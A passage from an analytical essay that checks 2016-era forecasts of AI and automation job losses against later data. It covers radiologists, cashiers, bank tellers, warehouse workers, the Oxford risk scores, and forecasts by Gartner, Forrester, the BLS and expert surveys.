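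Many hospitals had backlogs. Demand for scans grew faster than the supply of people to read them, as the population aged and doctors ordered more imaging. The number of radiologists treating patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, rose from about 31,000 in 2014 to about 36,000 in 2023, according to the Neiman Health Policy Institute, a research group with ties to the profession. That is more than the OEWS count of 26,770, partly because OEWS counts only employees and many radiologists are partners in their own practices.

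The number of radiologists doesn't fully reflect this demand, because training places are limited and a new doctor needs at least five years to qualify. Pay and vacancies are better indicators. Average pay rose 48 percent between the 2015 and 2025 surveys by Medscape, a medical news site, from about $351,000 to about $520,000. After inflation, the rise was roughly 10 percent. The CCIA's *What Bank Tellers and Radiologists Can Tell Us about Our Job Security* (2026) describes a critical shortage, with some hospitals taking months to clear their scans. The CCIA is a lobby group for technology companies, which benefit if people believe that AI is no threat to jobs. But Britain is short of radiologists too. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated in 2024 that the country had 29 percent fewer than it needed.

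Following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse. American hospitals train roughly 1,100 radiologists a year. If they had stopped taking new trainees in 2017, the first group lost would have been the one due to qualify in 2022. By the end of 2026, the country would have had about 5,500 fewer radiologists, a loss of around one in seven.

According to the CCIA, Hinton has since acknowledged that he spoke too broadly, thought only about image analysis and got the timing wrong. He now expects radiologists to work with AI that makes them faster and more accurate. The CCIA's main example of the profession's growth is the Mayo Clinic, which had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 in 2025, an increase of 55 percent. The number of radiologists grew far more slowly in the rest of the country.

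### Cashiers

In December 2016 the White House said drivers and cashiers were likely to face "displacement from or a restructuring of their current jobs", but gave no date or number. Frey and Osborne had already given cashiers an automation risk score of 0.97.

That same month Amazon announced a shop with no checkouts. Cameras and shelf sensors recorded what customers picked up, and the company charged them after they left. The system used AI to replace cashiers, but it did not spread far. Amazon removed it from its larger supermarkets in 2024, and in January 2026 said it would close its remaining shops of this kind. It still sells the technology to other businesses.

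Self-checkout had a much larger effect, and the basic machine needs no AI. It has a barcode reader, a payment terminal and usually a scale that checks whether the customer has bagged the item. Supermarkets have used such machines since the 1990s. Scanning, the cashier's main task, is still manual, but the customer does it unpaid. If a shop with six cashiers replaces four of its tills with eight machines watched by one employee, it needs three checkout staff instead of six.

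The number of cashiers rose after the forecasts, to about 3.6 million in 2018, then fell to about 3.3 million in May 2020, early in the pandemic, and to 3.1 million by 2025. Online sales grew from about 7 percent of American retail sales in 2015 to about 16 percent in 2025, and online orders need workers to collect the goods but no cashiers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.9 million stock clerks and order fillers in 2015 and 2.8 million in 2025, an increase of more than twice the number of cashier jobs lost. Many of the new jobs were in warehouses, often far from the shops that had cut staff.

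The counts don't show how much of the decline in cashier jobs came from self-checkout and how much from online shopping. Theft has limited shops' use of self-checkout. In 2024 Dollar General, a discount chain, removed it from about 12,000 of its stores, partly to reduce losses from unpaid goods. Some retailers now use cameras with image recognition to catch items that customers fail to scan. The cameras may let them keep more self-checkout machines, but were introduced too late to explain much of the decline.

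### Bank tellers

Bank tellers had an automation risk score of 0.98, and their numbers have fallen faster than those of cashiers. Yet writers who think fears about automation are exaggerated often cite tellers, because the number of tellers grew for decades after banks installed cash machines.

American banks began using cash machines in 1969 and installed them widely in the 1970s and 1980s. The machines took over the teller's most common task, handing out cash. By 2010 the country had about 400,000 of them. Over the three decades to 2010, the number of tellers rose from around 500,000 to nearly 600,000, according to figures the CCIA cites from James Bessen, an economist at Boston University.

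Bessen's explanation starts from the cost of running a branch:

number of tellers = number of branches × tellers per branch

Cash machines reduced the number of tellers that each branch needed. The average in an urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to attract customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent over the same period. The remaining tellers spent less time counting out notes and more time answering questions and selling loans or credit cards.

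Those figures don't fully explain the growth in tellers. Multiplying 13/20 by 1.43 gives 0.93, so by this calculation urban branches had about 7 percent fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988. The new branches made up for most of the loss, but the overall growth must have come from other places or other years. American payroll employment also grew by more than 40 percent between 1980 and 2010, about twice as fast as the number of tellers, so there might well have been more tellers without cash machines.

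Banks opened more branches because of deregulation as well as lower branch costs. For much of the twentieth century, American laws restricted where a bank could open branches. States relaxed their rules in the 1970s and 1980s, and a 1994 federal law let banks expand across state lines, so some of the growth in branches would have happened without cash machines.

Mobile banking, by contrast, reduced the number of bank branches. Customers who can pay bills, move money and deposit cheques on their phones have little reason to visit one. In Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation surveys, the share of households with a bank account that mainly used a phone for banking rose from about 10 percent in 2015 to 48 percent in 2023. The number of branches fell from about 93,000 in 2015 to about 76,000 in 2025.

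Dividing tellers by branches gives about 5.4 tellers per branch in 2015 and 4.3 in 2025. The number of branches and the number of tellers per branch each fell by nearly a fifth, which together account for the 34 percent drop in tellers. The ratios are slightly too high because the teller count includes credit union tellers, but this has little effect on the trend.

AI had a minor role in this decline. Software that reads handwritten amounts on cheques was one of the first commercial uses of neural networks, in the 1990s, and depositing a cheque by phone uses later versions of that software. Banks also use machine learning to detect fraud. But people stay out of branches mostly because of ordinary smartphone software, and the decline was well under way before language models could answer customers' questions.

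### Comparing the four

The largest job losses came from barcode scanners and banking apps, which were already common in 2016 and let customers do work that employees used to do. The forecasts about drivers and radiologists depended on machines doing skilled work with little or no supervision. Aurora did not manage this commercially with trucks until 2025, several years later than had seemed likely in 2016. Radiology software arrived sooner, but it did only part of a radiologist's job, and hospitals' need for radiologists was growing.

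Pay was a misleading guide to which of these jobs were disappearing. Between 2015 and 2025, median pay rose by 70 percent for cashiers and 63 percent for tellers, but by 46 percent for heavy-truck drivers. Many states raised their minimum wages, and after the pandemic short-staffed employers increased low wages the most. Higher wages also give shops more reason to buy self-checkout machines, so the pay rises may have caused some of the job losses.

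Case histories like these are useful for showing how a technology affects a job. The history of tellers before 2010 refutes the claim that employment must fall when a machine takes over an occupation's main task, but one case can't show how often it does fall. The four occupations account for about 3.5 percent of American jobs, and they are well known because people used them in arguments, not because they are typical. Handel's 27 occupations are a broader sample, though the pessimists had picked those too.

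Conclusions about automation depend as much on the dates chosen as on the occupation. Teller employment up to 2010 can be used to argue that automation creates jobs, while the loss of nearly half of teller jobs since then can be used to argue that it destroys them. The CCIA's article mentions that teller numbers fell in the 2010s, but it ends by reassuring readers that tellers became "relationship bankers" rather than disappearing.

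## Whether the automation risk scores predicted which jobs shrank

In the United States, occupations with high automation risk scores have generally grown more slowly than those with low scores, and similar tests in Ireland and across 21 OECD countries suggest the same. But the link is weak. In American data for 2013 to 2018, an older division of jobs into routine and non-routine work predicted growth better than the scores did.

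### A correct ranking with the wrong total

Scores can rank occupations correctly and still be badly wrong about how many jobs will be lost. Suppose an economy has five occupations with 100 workers each, and a reader takes each score to be the share of jobs that will disappear.

| Score | Jobs at the start | Jobs the reader expects later | Actual jobs later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 102 |
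| 0.7 | 100 | 30 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 70 | 108 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Total | 500 | 250 | 530 |

The reader expected half of all jobs to go, but employment rose by 6 percent. The scores still ranked the occupations in exactly the right order, because growth was slower wherever the score was higher. The correlation between score and growth measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and here it is −1, the strongest possible negative value. Adding 50 percentage points to every occupation's growth would leave it at −1, so a correlation can't show whether the forecast for total employment was wrong.

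The correlation in the real data is much weaker. *Oops*, a 2022 article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours faster automation, compared the Oxford scores with changes in American employment from 2013 to the end of 2021. Occupations with higher risk scores tended to do worse, and the correlation was 0.26 in size.

The risk scores account for about 7 percent of the variation in growth between occupations (the square of the correlation, 0.26 × 0.26). If scores and growth both followed bell curves, then of two occupations picked at random, the one with the higher risk score would have grown more slowly about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

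ITIF's article gives more prominence to two examples. The number of insurance underwriters, whom it describes as having the highest risk, grew by 16.4 percent, while the number of recreational therapists, who had the lowest risk, fell by 8.9 percent. The scores were wrong about both, but underwriters shared their score of 0.99 with several other occupations, including telemarketers, whose number fell steeply. With a correlation as weak as 0.26, it is easy to find striking examples for and against the scores.

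### American occupations from 2013 to 2018

Coelli and Borland, who had criticised the labels behind the scores, also ran a fuller test of the scores' predictions. Using Bureau of Labor Statistics employment counts, they calculated how much 701 of the 702 occupations grew or shrank between 2013 and 2018. They gave large occupations more weight, so cashiers counted for far more than watch repairers.

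Occupations below the high-risk threshold of 0.7 grew by 10.9 percent, and those at or above it grew by 7.4 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of a real difference. Using the full scores instead of a single cut-off gave a clearer result:

growth in percent = 13.0 − 6.6 × score

By this equation, an occupation with a score of 0 would have grown by 13.0 percent over the five years, and one with a score of 1 by 6.4 percent. Chance would produce a slope this steep less than 1 percent of the time. But the scores accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth, even less than in ITIF's comparison. ITIF's covered a different period, ending in 2021, when many restaurants and hotels had not yet recovered from the pandemic. Many restaurant jobs have high scores, so the pandemic may have made the scores look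 more accurate than they were.

Personal care aides counted as high risk, but their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million in these five years. That increase alone added more than 1 percentage point to the growth of the high-risk group.

### Why the scores added little

Economists already had a simpler way to predict which jobs technology would affect. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had divided work according to whether it follows explicit rules and whether it is mainly mental or manual. Coelli and Borland used this division to sort occupations into four groups:

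- **Routine mental work:** office and sales jobs.
- **Routine manual work:** production workers and machine operators, a group in which they also put drivers.
- **Non-routine mental work:** managers, professionals and technicians.
- **Non-routine manual work:** food service, cleaning, security and personal services.

They then reran the regression with these groups included. They also tried an index of how routine each occupation's tasks are, which was available for 666 of the occupations.

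| Information used to explain growth | Change in growth as the score goes from 0 to 1 | Probability of a result this large by chance | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | −6.6 points | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Four groups alone | | | 8.2% |
| Four groups and score | −2.7 points | 35% | 8.4% |
| Routine index alone | | | 5.3% |
| Routine index and score | −1.6 points | 70% | 5.4% |

The four occupational groups alone explained 8.2 percent of the variation in growth, and adding the Oxford scores raised that to just 8.4 percent. This is what Coelli and Borland meant when they concluded that the scores did not "add value". The routine index relies on official job descriptions from the 1970s, yet it explained about twice as much of the variation as the Oxford scores, which machine-learning researchers helped create in 2013.

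The scores added so little because they largely repeated the older division. In 2013, 81 percent of workers in routine mental jobs were in high-risk occupations, compared with 12 percent in non-routine mental jobs. When two measures overlap this much, their effects are hard to separate in a regression, so the result doesn't show that the scores contained no information.

The older division did not predict job growth especially well either. Its success came entirely from office and sales jobs, which grew by about 1 percent while each of the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. It also implied that routine manual jobs would lag, but they grew about as fast as professional ones. Simply predicting slow growth for office and sales jobs would have worked as well as the four-group division and better than the Oxford scores.

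Five years is a short period, so Coelli and Borland repeated the test for 2010 to 2018. Over that period, the score alone explained 1 percent of the variation. With the four groups included, higher scores went with slightly faster growth, but the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

They also examined whether the scores would have done better if consistent with Frey and Osborne's own theory, which treats dexterity and cramped workplaces as obstacles to automation. From 2013 to 2018, occupations in the bottom third on these features grew 6.3 percentage points less than those in the middle third, as the theory suggests. Those in the top third also grew slightly less than the middle third, which doesn't fit the theory, although that difference could be chance. The theory may have predicted job growth better than the scores did, but this evidence is weak.

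The overlap with routine work also makes it hard to attribute the slow growth of high-risk jobs to AI. Employers were already cutting routine office jobs before deep learning became useful, as shown by the early declines of telemarketers and ticket agents in Michael Handel's BLS study. Scores that only identified routine jobs would have correlated with slow growth after 2013 even without new AI.

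### Tests outside the United States

The result most favourable to the forecasters comes from the OECD economists Georgieff and Milanez, who studied 38 broad occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarises their findings. Total employment rose in every country, by between 3.3 percent (Finland) and 23.5 percent (Ireland). But employment in the riskier half of the occupations grew by 6 percent on average, compared with 18 percent in the safer half.

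Georgieff and Milanez used the OECD's own risk estimates, so they did not test the Oxford scores directly. The estimates give the share of jobs at high risk within each occupation, from 1 percent for chief executives and senior officials to 50 percent for food preparation assistants. They also start from the 70 Oxford labels, but they account for differences between workers in the same occupation. A "high-risk" occupation here is one in the riskier half of the 38, not one with a score of 0.7 or more.

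The averages also give every occupation equal weight, regardless of how many people work in it. Average growth was 12 percent by this method, but total employment grew by an average of only 8.4 percent. The gap between 6 and 18 percent therefore describes a typical occupation better than a typical worker.

The OECD called its estimates "good predictors" of employment growth, which is fair for the broad pattern but too generous for single occupations. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk but the second-fastest growth, after computing professionals. The OECD also described every occupation that shrank as high risk, but one of them, sales workers, ranked slightly below average in its own risk estimates.

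Employment grew no more slowly in countries with a larger share of jobs at high risk, though that share ranged from 6.5 percent in Norway to 34.6 percent in Slovakia. The OECD suggested that automation might have raised productivity, lowered prices and increased demand, creating enough jobs to make up for those it removed. Productivity did grow somewhat faster in the higher-risk countries, but this is weak support for the explanation because many of them were poorer countries that were catching up with the rest.

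Employment grew more slowly in risky occupations, but the employment rate of less educated people kept pace with that of other groups. In 2012, 74 percent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13 percent of highly educated workers. Their employment rate kept pace because the number of less educated people fell along with the demand for their labor, as older workers with little schooling retired and younger people stayed in education longer.

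In a smaller test, Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, matched the original 70 hand-labelled occupations to broad groups in the Irish labour force survey (*Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation*, 2020). It chose Ireland partly because the country had been more exposed to digital technology than other member states. Between 2013 and 2018, the groups labelled automatable did worse than the others, but they declined by only 2 percent on average, and almost 40 percent of them grew.

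Even that small decline overstates the losses, because Cedefop measured each group's share of employees, not its number of workers. Irish employment was growing quickly, so a group whose share fell by 2 percent would normally still have gained workers. The matching was also rough. Sheet metal workers, for example, represented everyone in the metal and machinery trades. When the labels within a group differed, Cedefop used the majority label.

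### Results that run past the pandemic

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr compared American employment and wages in 2019 and 2024 across occupations with high, moderate and low Oxford scores. Employment did worse in the high-risk and moderate-risk groups than in the low-risk group, while wages rose in all three.

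The ranking therefore still held roughly a decade after Frey and Osborne published it. Comparing 2019 with 2024 leaves out the worst of the pandemic but not its lasting effects. One of these was a faster move to online shopping, which hit shop assistants and cashiers, who both had very high scores. Broady and colleagues concluded that such scores are better at indicating which jobs will be reorganised than at forecasting job losses.

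Using a different score can reverse the result. In Britain, *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that occupations with high exposure in 2017 on a newer AI index tended to make up a larger share of employment by 2023–24.

### Whether people in risky jobs became unemployed

Employment counts can miss people who lose their jobs. If a bank dismisses ten tellers and hires ten others with different skills, the number of tellers stays the same, but ten people are out of work. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore used records from state unemployment insurance offices for 2010 to 2020. For each broad occupational group, state and month, they calculated

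unemployment risk = people receiving benefits / (people receiving benefits + people employed)

If 5,000 construction workers in a state were receiving benefits and 95,000 were working, their unemployment risk would be 5 percent. This measure often moved differently from employment. Among computing workers in Nebraska, for example, unemployment risk tended to rise when the occupation's share of employment rose.

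On their own, the Oxford scores explained almost none of the variation in unemployment risk (0.1 percent). The scores by Arntz and colleagues, which rated individual workers, explained 10.7 percent, the most of any single measure.

Combining the measures worked much better. Frank and colleagues began with a model that used education, skills, state, year and month, which explained 57.4 percent of the variation. Adding a set of scores for exposure to computers, software, robots and AI raised this to 75.5 percent. The scores from different studies differed so much that each could add new information. The researchers took the gain as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, but acknowledged that they had not established cause and effect.

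The scores improved the prediction, but there is reason to doubt that they did so by identifying workers whom machines had replaced. In the model that combined the Oxford score with the other measures, a higher Oxford score went with lower unemployment risk, the opposite of what the score was meant to predict.

The data also cover only about two dozen broad occupational groups, and each group's exposure scores stay the same from year to year, so a dozen scores together can almost identify the group. A model could therefore use the scores to predict that construction workers claim benefits more often than teachers, which was true long before AI. The researchers tested the model on data they hadn't used to fit it, but this doesn't solve the problem because those data contain the same groups. A more convincing test would check whether unemployment risk rose over time in the exposed groups relative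 to the others.

### Whether the jobs became more automated

The tests above compare scores with employment or unemployment, which depend on much more than automation. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) studied automation itself, using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They tested how well two published measures of vulnerability to automation, along with pay and employment, predicted those reports.

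Together, these explained about 15 percent of the variation. But 25 ordinary job features from O*NET, the government database Frey and Osborne used, explained about 55 percent, and the vulnerability measures added little to them. Hanson's blog post *No Recent Automation Revolution* mentions two of these features: whether equipment sets the pace of the work and how important it is to repeat the same tasks. Both would have been familiar to a factory engineer in the 1950s. The best predictors also stayed the same over the two decades, so there was no sign that a new kind of automation had begun affecting different jobs.

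Scholl and Hanson also found no unusual changes in pay or employment in jobs that became more automated. So even a score that predicted automation perfectly could have failed to predict job losses. Twenty years of gradual automation can't show what a much faster change would do, so they went too far in concluding that workers had little to fear even if an automation revolution did come.

### Useless or right about the direction

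Critics and defenders of the scores can both cite these results. ITIF treats the weak correlation as part of a failed forecast. The defenders' best argument is that the scores estimated only what machines could do, so they could not explain most changes in employment, which also depends on ageing, trade and fashion. On that view, the slower growth that occurred in high-risk jobs is all that anyone should have expected.

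The slower growth of high-risk jobs was not a successful prediction by Frey and Osborne, who wrote that they made "no attempt to forecast future changes in the occupational composition of employment". That disclaimer may also excuse the misses. They did suggest that the scores were a rough timeline, but the tests count against this because high-risk occupations as a group kept growing.

In Coelli and Borland's data, employment in high-risk occupations grew by 7.4 percent in five years, compared with 10.9 percent in the others. The size of this gap matters more than its existence. If those rates continued for 20 years, employment in the high-risk occupations would be 12 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. These occupations accounted for about 48 percent of jobs in 2013, so the shortfall would be roughly 6 percent of all jobs, even if automation caused the whole gap.

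## How the bets and other dated forecasts turned out

Forecasters who predicted large net losses of American jobs by 2025 or 2026 were wrong, most by a wide margin. The clearest case is a bet in which one side expected robots to halve warehouse employment, which instead doubled. The government's ten-year projections came closer on total employment but were also too low, and they missed the decline in shop jobs.

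### The warehouse bet

In 2016 Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, bet the economist Robert Seamans that robots would take half of the jobs in American warehousing and storage within ten years. According to the R Street Institute, Mollick thought employment would drop to 450,000. FRED's *Employment for Transportation and Warehousing* lists 938,500 jobs in the industry for 2016, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage* lists 1,839,200 for October 2026, about four times Mollick's number.

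R Street paraphrases the bet without quoting its terms, so it is unclear which month or which official count was to settle it. The forecast missed by so much that the choice of month or count doesn't change the result.

A count of jobs is easy to check, which was an advantage in 2016. Seamans's *We Won't Even Know If A Robot Takes Your Job* complained in January 2017 that robots were everywhere except in the data, because nearly all research relied on a single source of robot figures. But job counts measure the effect of robots only indirectly. Mollick could have won because of a deep recession rather than robots, and rising demand could have hidden a lot of work that robots had taken over.

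For Mollick to be right, warehouses had to raise productivity much faster than they ever had. Their output rose by 9 percent between 2016 and 2024. For half the workforce to handle that much, each worker would have had to produce 2.2 times as much as before, which means growth of about 8 percent a year for a decade. In the fastest ten years on record, from 1992 to 2002, output per hour rose by 54 percent in total. The same gain would have cut employment by a little under 30 percent.

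Output per hour in warehouses doubled between 1992 and 2014, but total output nearly quadrupled, so the number of jobs there rose by 84 percent.

### Why warehouses hired so many people

Measured productivity in warehouses fell sharply after 2014. The table combines the job counts with two BLS indexes, both set to 100 in 2017, from FRED's *Real Sectoral Output for Transportation and Warehousing* and *Labor Productivity for Transportation and Warehousing*.

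| Warehousing and storage | 2016 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 96.1 | 105.2 | +9% |
| Output per hour worked | 106.4 | 61.2 | −42% |
| Jobs | 938,500 | 1,861,800 | +98% |

By 2024 warehouse output per hour had fallen back to roughly its 1992 level. If it had stayed at its 2016 level, warehouses would have needed only about 1.03 million workers in 2024. On these figures, nine-tenths of the new jobs came from lower productivity and one-tenth from growth in output.

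This seems to contradict the usual explanation that online shopping created the jobs, but both can be true if online orders need far more handling than the output index captures. A forklift driver might take five minutes to move a pallet of 500 toys bound for one shop. If 500 families order the toy online instead, a worker who picks 100 items an hour needs five hours to pick them, and they still have to be packed. Online orders also tend to pass through several buildings on the way to the customer. The index leaves out services that related warehouses provide to each other, so the extra stops probably add hours without adding much measured output.

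The number of parcels shipped is a rough alternative measure of the work. ITIF's *Why Policymakers Should Support Robotic Automation to Solve the Productivity Crunch* (2023) reports that Americans shipped 11.8 billion parcels in 2015 and 21.2 billion in 2022, an increase of 80 percent. Warehouse jobs rose by 127 percent over the same years, so parcels per job fell by about a fifth, while the official index fell by more than two-fifths. Not every parcel passes through a warehouse in this industry, but the comparison suggests that the decline was real but smaller than the official figures indicate.

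ITIF, which favours automation, attributes the decline to fast growth, the difficulty of picking individual orders and the disruption of the pandemic. It also explains why managers hired people instead of buying machines. The average American warehouse was 43 years old in 2022, and many had layouts unsuited to modern equipment. Installing robots can mean suspending operations, which is risky for a business with thin profit margins. Some of the machines also came late. Boston Dynamics began selling Stretch, a robot that unloads boxes from trucks, only in March 2022, a few months before the date by which Vivek Wadhwa had expected robots to be loading self-driving trucks at Amazon.

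Amazon's workforce grew as it added robots. In 2012 it acquired Kiva Systems, whose low wheeled robots carry shelves to a worker who stands in one place and picks out the items. At the end of 2016 Amazon had about 45,000 robots and 341,000 employees. In 2025 it had about a million robots and nearly 1.6 million employees, including office staff and supermarket workers. The robots had eliminated most of the walking, but people still did most of the picking because goods vary so much in shape, weight and softness.

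Calum Chace, a British writer who expects machines to cause mass unemployment eventually, argues that automation did reduce the number of people Amazon needed for each dollar of value added. Chace says the company kept hiring because online shopping was growing fast and Amazon was taking customers from other retailers. That is plausible, but productivity fell across the industry as a whole, and the industry figures don't show Amazon separately.

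### Warehouse jobs since 2022

The warehouse hiring boom is over. Employment peaked at 1,960,300 in June 2022, according to FreightWaves' *Monthly trucking employment report*, and was about 6 percent lower in October 2026. It fell by 55,000 in the year to January 2026 alone, according to FRED's *All Employees, Warehousing and Storage*, but barely changed between July and October.

Robots probably did not cause most of the early decline. Warehouse output fell by 8 percent between 2022 and 2024, as shoppers returned to their old habits and companies that had over-hired cut back. Output per hour, which should rise when machines replace workers, fell again in 2023 and grew by only 0.1 percent in 2024. Productivity figures are not yet available for 2025 or 2026, when the effect of newer robots would be easier to see.

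People still do most of the manual work. In 2025 the industry employed 457,740 stock clerks and order fillers and 433,060 people who move goods by hand. Together, those two occupations had about twice as many workers as Mollick expected in the entire industry.

RetailWire's *What Repercussions Will Result From Amazon’s Automation Push?* (2025) quotes a report on Amazon's internal plans, according to which executives told the board they hoped automation would let the company avoid adding to its American workforce while selling twice as many products by 2033. Amazon would then not have to hire more than 600,000 people it would otherwise need. RetailWire's own summary described this as replacing more than half a million workers, much as journalists in 2015 had reported claims about tasks as claims about jobs. The difference between replacing workers and not hiring them matters to current employees,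 but less to people who would have applied for those jobs.

Amazon also has a reason to automate that has little to do with wages. Some of its teams had warned that it could run out of people to hire, partly because warehouse workers quit or lost their jobs so quickly, Fortune (2025) reports. High turnover would also let the company shrink its workforce without mass layoffs. But in 2019 its director of robotics fulfilment told reporters that full automation of its warehouses was "at least 10 years" away, according to Mind Matters News (2019).

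Cost is still a large obstacle. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) rates warehouse jobs as highly exposed to the robots now on sale. It estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings, but that they are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3 percent of all job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. The current share is probably higher in warehouses, where the floors are flat and the work is repetitive.

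### Forecasts by institutions

Four institutions made the best-known dated forecasts of total employment.

The technology research firm Gartner predicted that software, robots and smart machines would take over one in three jobs by 2025. Peter Sondergaard, its head of research, announced the prediction at the company's conference in Orlando in October 2014, though R Street dates it to 2015. In 2017 Gartner forecast that by 2020 AI would create 2.3 million jobs and eliminate only 1.8 million.

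In January 2016 the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, forecast a net loss of 5.1 million jobs between 2015 and 2020 in 15 large economies, with 7.1 million lost and 2 million gained. It based the forecast on a survey of personnel chiefs at 371 large employers, and included causes other than automation. The net loss was about 0.3 percent of the almost 1.9 billion workers in those economies. American payrolls alone grew by 9 million between 2015 and 2019. The pandemic then cut world employment by about 114 million in 2020, according to the International Labour Organization, which makes it impossible to detect a change of 5 million at the forecast's end date.

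J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the market research firm Forrester, predicted in 2015 that automation would eliminate 22.7 million American jobs by 2025 and create 13.6 million, for a net loss of 9.1 million. Payrolls grew by nearly 17 million over that period. Automation could still have caused the net loss he predicted, but only if everything else added about 26 million jobs, an increase of 18 percent in ten years. This is unlikely, because American payrolls last grew that fast in the 1990s.

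**The Bureau of Labor Statistics** publishes projections that are the usual benchmark, because they extend past trends in each industry and occupation and assume no sudden break. In December 2015 it projected that total employment, including the self-employed, would grow from 150.5 million in 2014 to 160.3 million in 2024. Employment actually reached about 170 million, growing about twice as much as projected, partly because ageing pulled a smaller share of adults out of the labour force than the Bureau had expected.

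The Bureau's forecasts for individual industries were often worse. It expected factories to lose about 800,000 jobs, but they gained several hundred thousand. It expected transport and warehousing to add fewer than 150,000, but the sector added nearly 2 million, so the Bureau foresaw the warehouse boom no better than Mollick did. It also projected 7 percent more retail salespersons and 2 percent more cashiers, but both occupations shrank. The Oxford scores, which were above 0.9 for both, were a better guide there.

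The table also includes a slightly later forecast by Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese AI executive. The New York Times has since reported that Lee predicted in 2017 that AI would displace half of the workforce within ten years.

| Forecast | Horizon | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mollick: US warehouse jobs halve, to about 450,000 | 2026 | 1.84 million in October 2026 | Wrong |
| Gartner: machines take over a third of jobs | 2025 | US payrolls 12% higher than in 2015 | Wrong |
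| World Economic Forum: net loss of 5.1 million jobs in 15 economies | 2020 | Strong growth in the US to 2019, then the pandemic | No fair test at the end date |
| Forrester: automation removes a net 9.1 million US jobs | 2025 | US payrolls up by nearly 17 million | Very probably wrong |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics: 160.3 million US jobs | 2024 | About 170 million | Right direction, half the growth |
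| Bureau of Labor Statistics: US factories lose about 0.8 million jobs | 2024 | A gain of several hundred thousand | Wrong |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics: 7% more US retail salespersons | 2024 | A substantial fall | Wrong |
| Lee: AI displaces half of the workforce | 2027 | US unemployment at 4% in November 2026 | Still running, almost certainly wrong |

This record is too small to rank the forecasters, because most of the people in the table made only one remembered forecast. Even five each would be too few to rank them reliably. Suppose one forecaster is right 70 percent of the time and another 50 percent, and both answer the same five yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the better forecaster has about a 64 percent chance of finishing ahead, a 20 percent chance of tying and a 16 percent chance of losing.

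The same strong labour market refuted the Gartner, Forrester and Mollick forecasts, so they count as closer to one failure than three. People also remember these forecasts partly because they were so far off. An analyst who predicted in 2015 that employment would grow slowly and steadily was about right, but was unlikely to appear in a retrospective ten years later.

### What the experts expected

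Surveys avoid some of this problem because they record many opinions, including unremarkable ones. In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked technology experts whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Of the 1,896 who answered, 48 percent said yes and 52 percent said no.

The 52 percent who expected no net job losses were probably right, given how much employment grew, though total employment can't fully answer the exact question Pew asked. The split doesn't mean that experts put the chance of net losses at 48 percent, because each person answered yes or no and some may have been nearly certain. Pew invited people it knew to be interested in the subject and let others join, so the respondents were not a random sample of experts.

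In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences for the paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and 352 replied. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could drive trucks by 2027 and do a retail salesperson's job by 2031, better and more cheaply than people. The forecast was about when machines would be able to do the work, so the truck date could prove right even if people still drove nearly every truck.

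That forecast has about a year left, and driverless trucks so far mostly handle the motorway part of a driver's job. The same researchers expected machines to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and language models could do this by about the end of 2022.

The respondents' answers about the distant future depended heavily on the wording. They gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within about 45 years. When the question was about every occupation instead, the figure was about 122 years. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. With a 77-year gap between answers to nearly the same question, the respondents can't have had precise expectations about either version.

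In early 2017, Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, surveyed experts and the public about the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne had labelled by hand. He asked which were at risk of automation in the next two decades. Robotics researchers picked 29 on average, AI researchers 31, and readers of a general news site between 36 and 37. Frey and Osborne had labelled 37 as automatable, which was closer to the public's answer than to that of other specialists.

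The public also gave human-level machines a 50 percent chance of arriving by about 2039, while both groups of experts put that date in the 2060s. This is some evidence that technologists don't overrate their own technology compared with everyone else, though the experts still thought more than 40 percent of the occupations were at risk. Walsh's two decades end in 2037. Rapid progress in AI since 2017 has made the public's earlier date seem more plausible than it did then.

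### Claims that nobody can score

In November 2016 Jim Carroll, a Canadian speaker on future trends, wrote that by some estimates 80 percent of jobs "might not exist in the same form in just 10 years". The ten years ended in November 2026, but no evidence could show the forecast to be wrong, despite its percentage and date. "Might" allows for any outcome, and "some estimates" attributes the number to somebody else. The largest problem is "in the same form". An accountant who used a new version of a spreadsheet program in 2026 had a job in a different form, and so did a radiologist whose software flagged urgent scans.

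Looking back on the line, Carroll (2026), in *Monday Mining*, concedes that jobs did not vanish at anywhere near 80 percent, but concludes that "not in the same form" was the more accurate prediction. Carroll supports this with figures for the share of business tasks that machines perform and for jobs displaced since 2025, but names no source for either. Neither figure measures how many jobs have changed form, so they would not settle the matter even if they were sourced.

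A forecaster could have made the claim testable by choosing a measure in advance, such as predicting that by November 2026, 80 percent of workers would be in occupations for which at least half of the tasks listed in O*NET had changed. That forecast would have been informative because it might well have failed.

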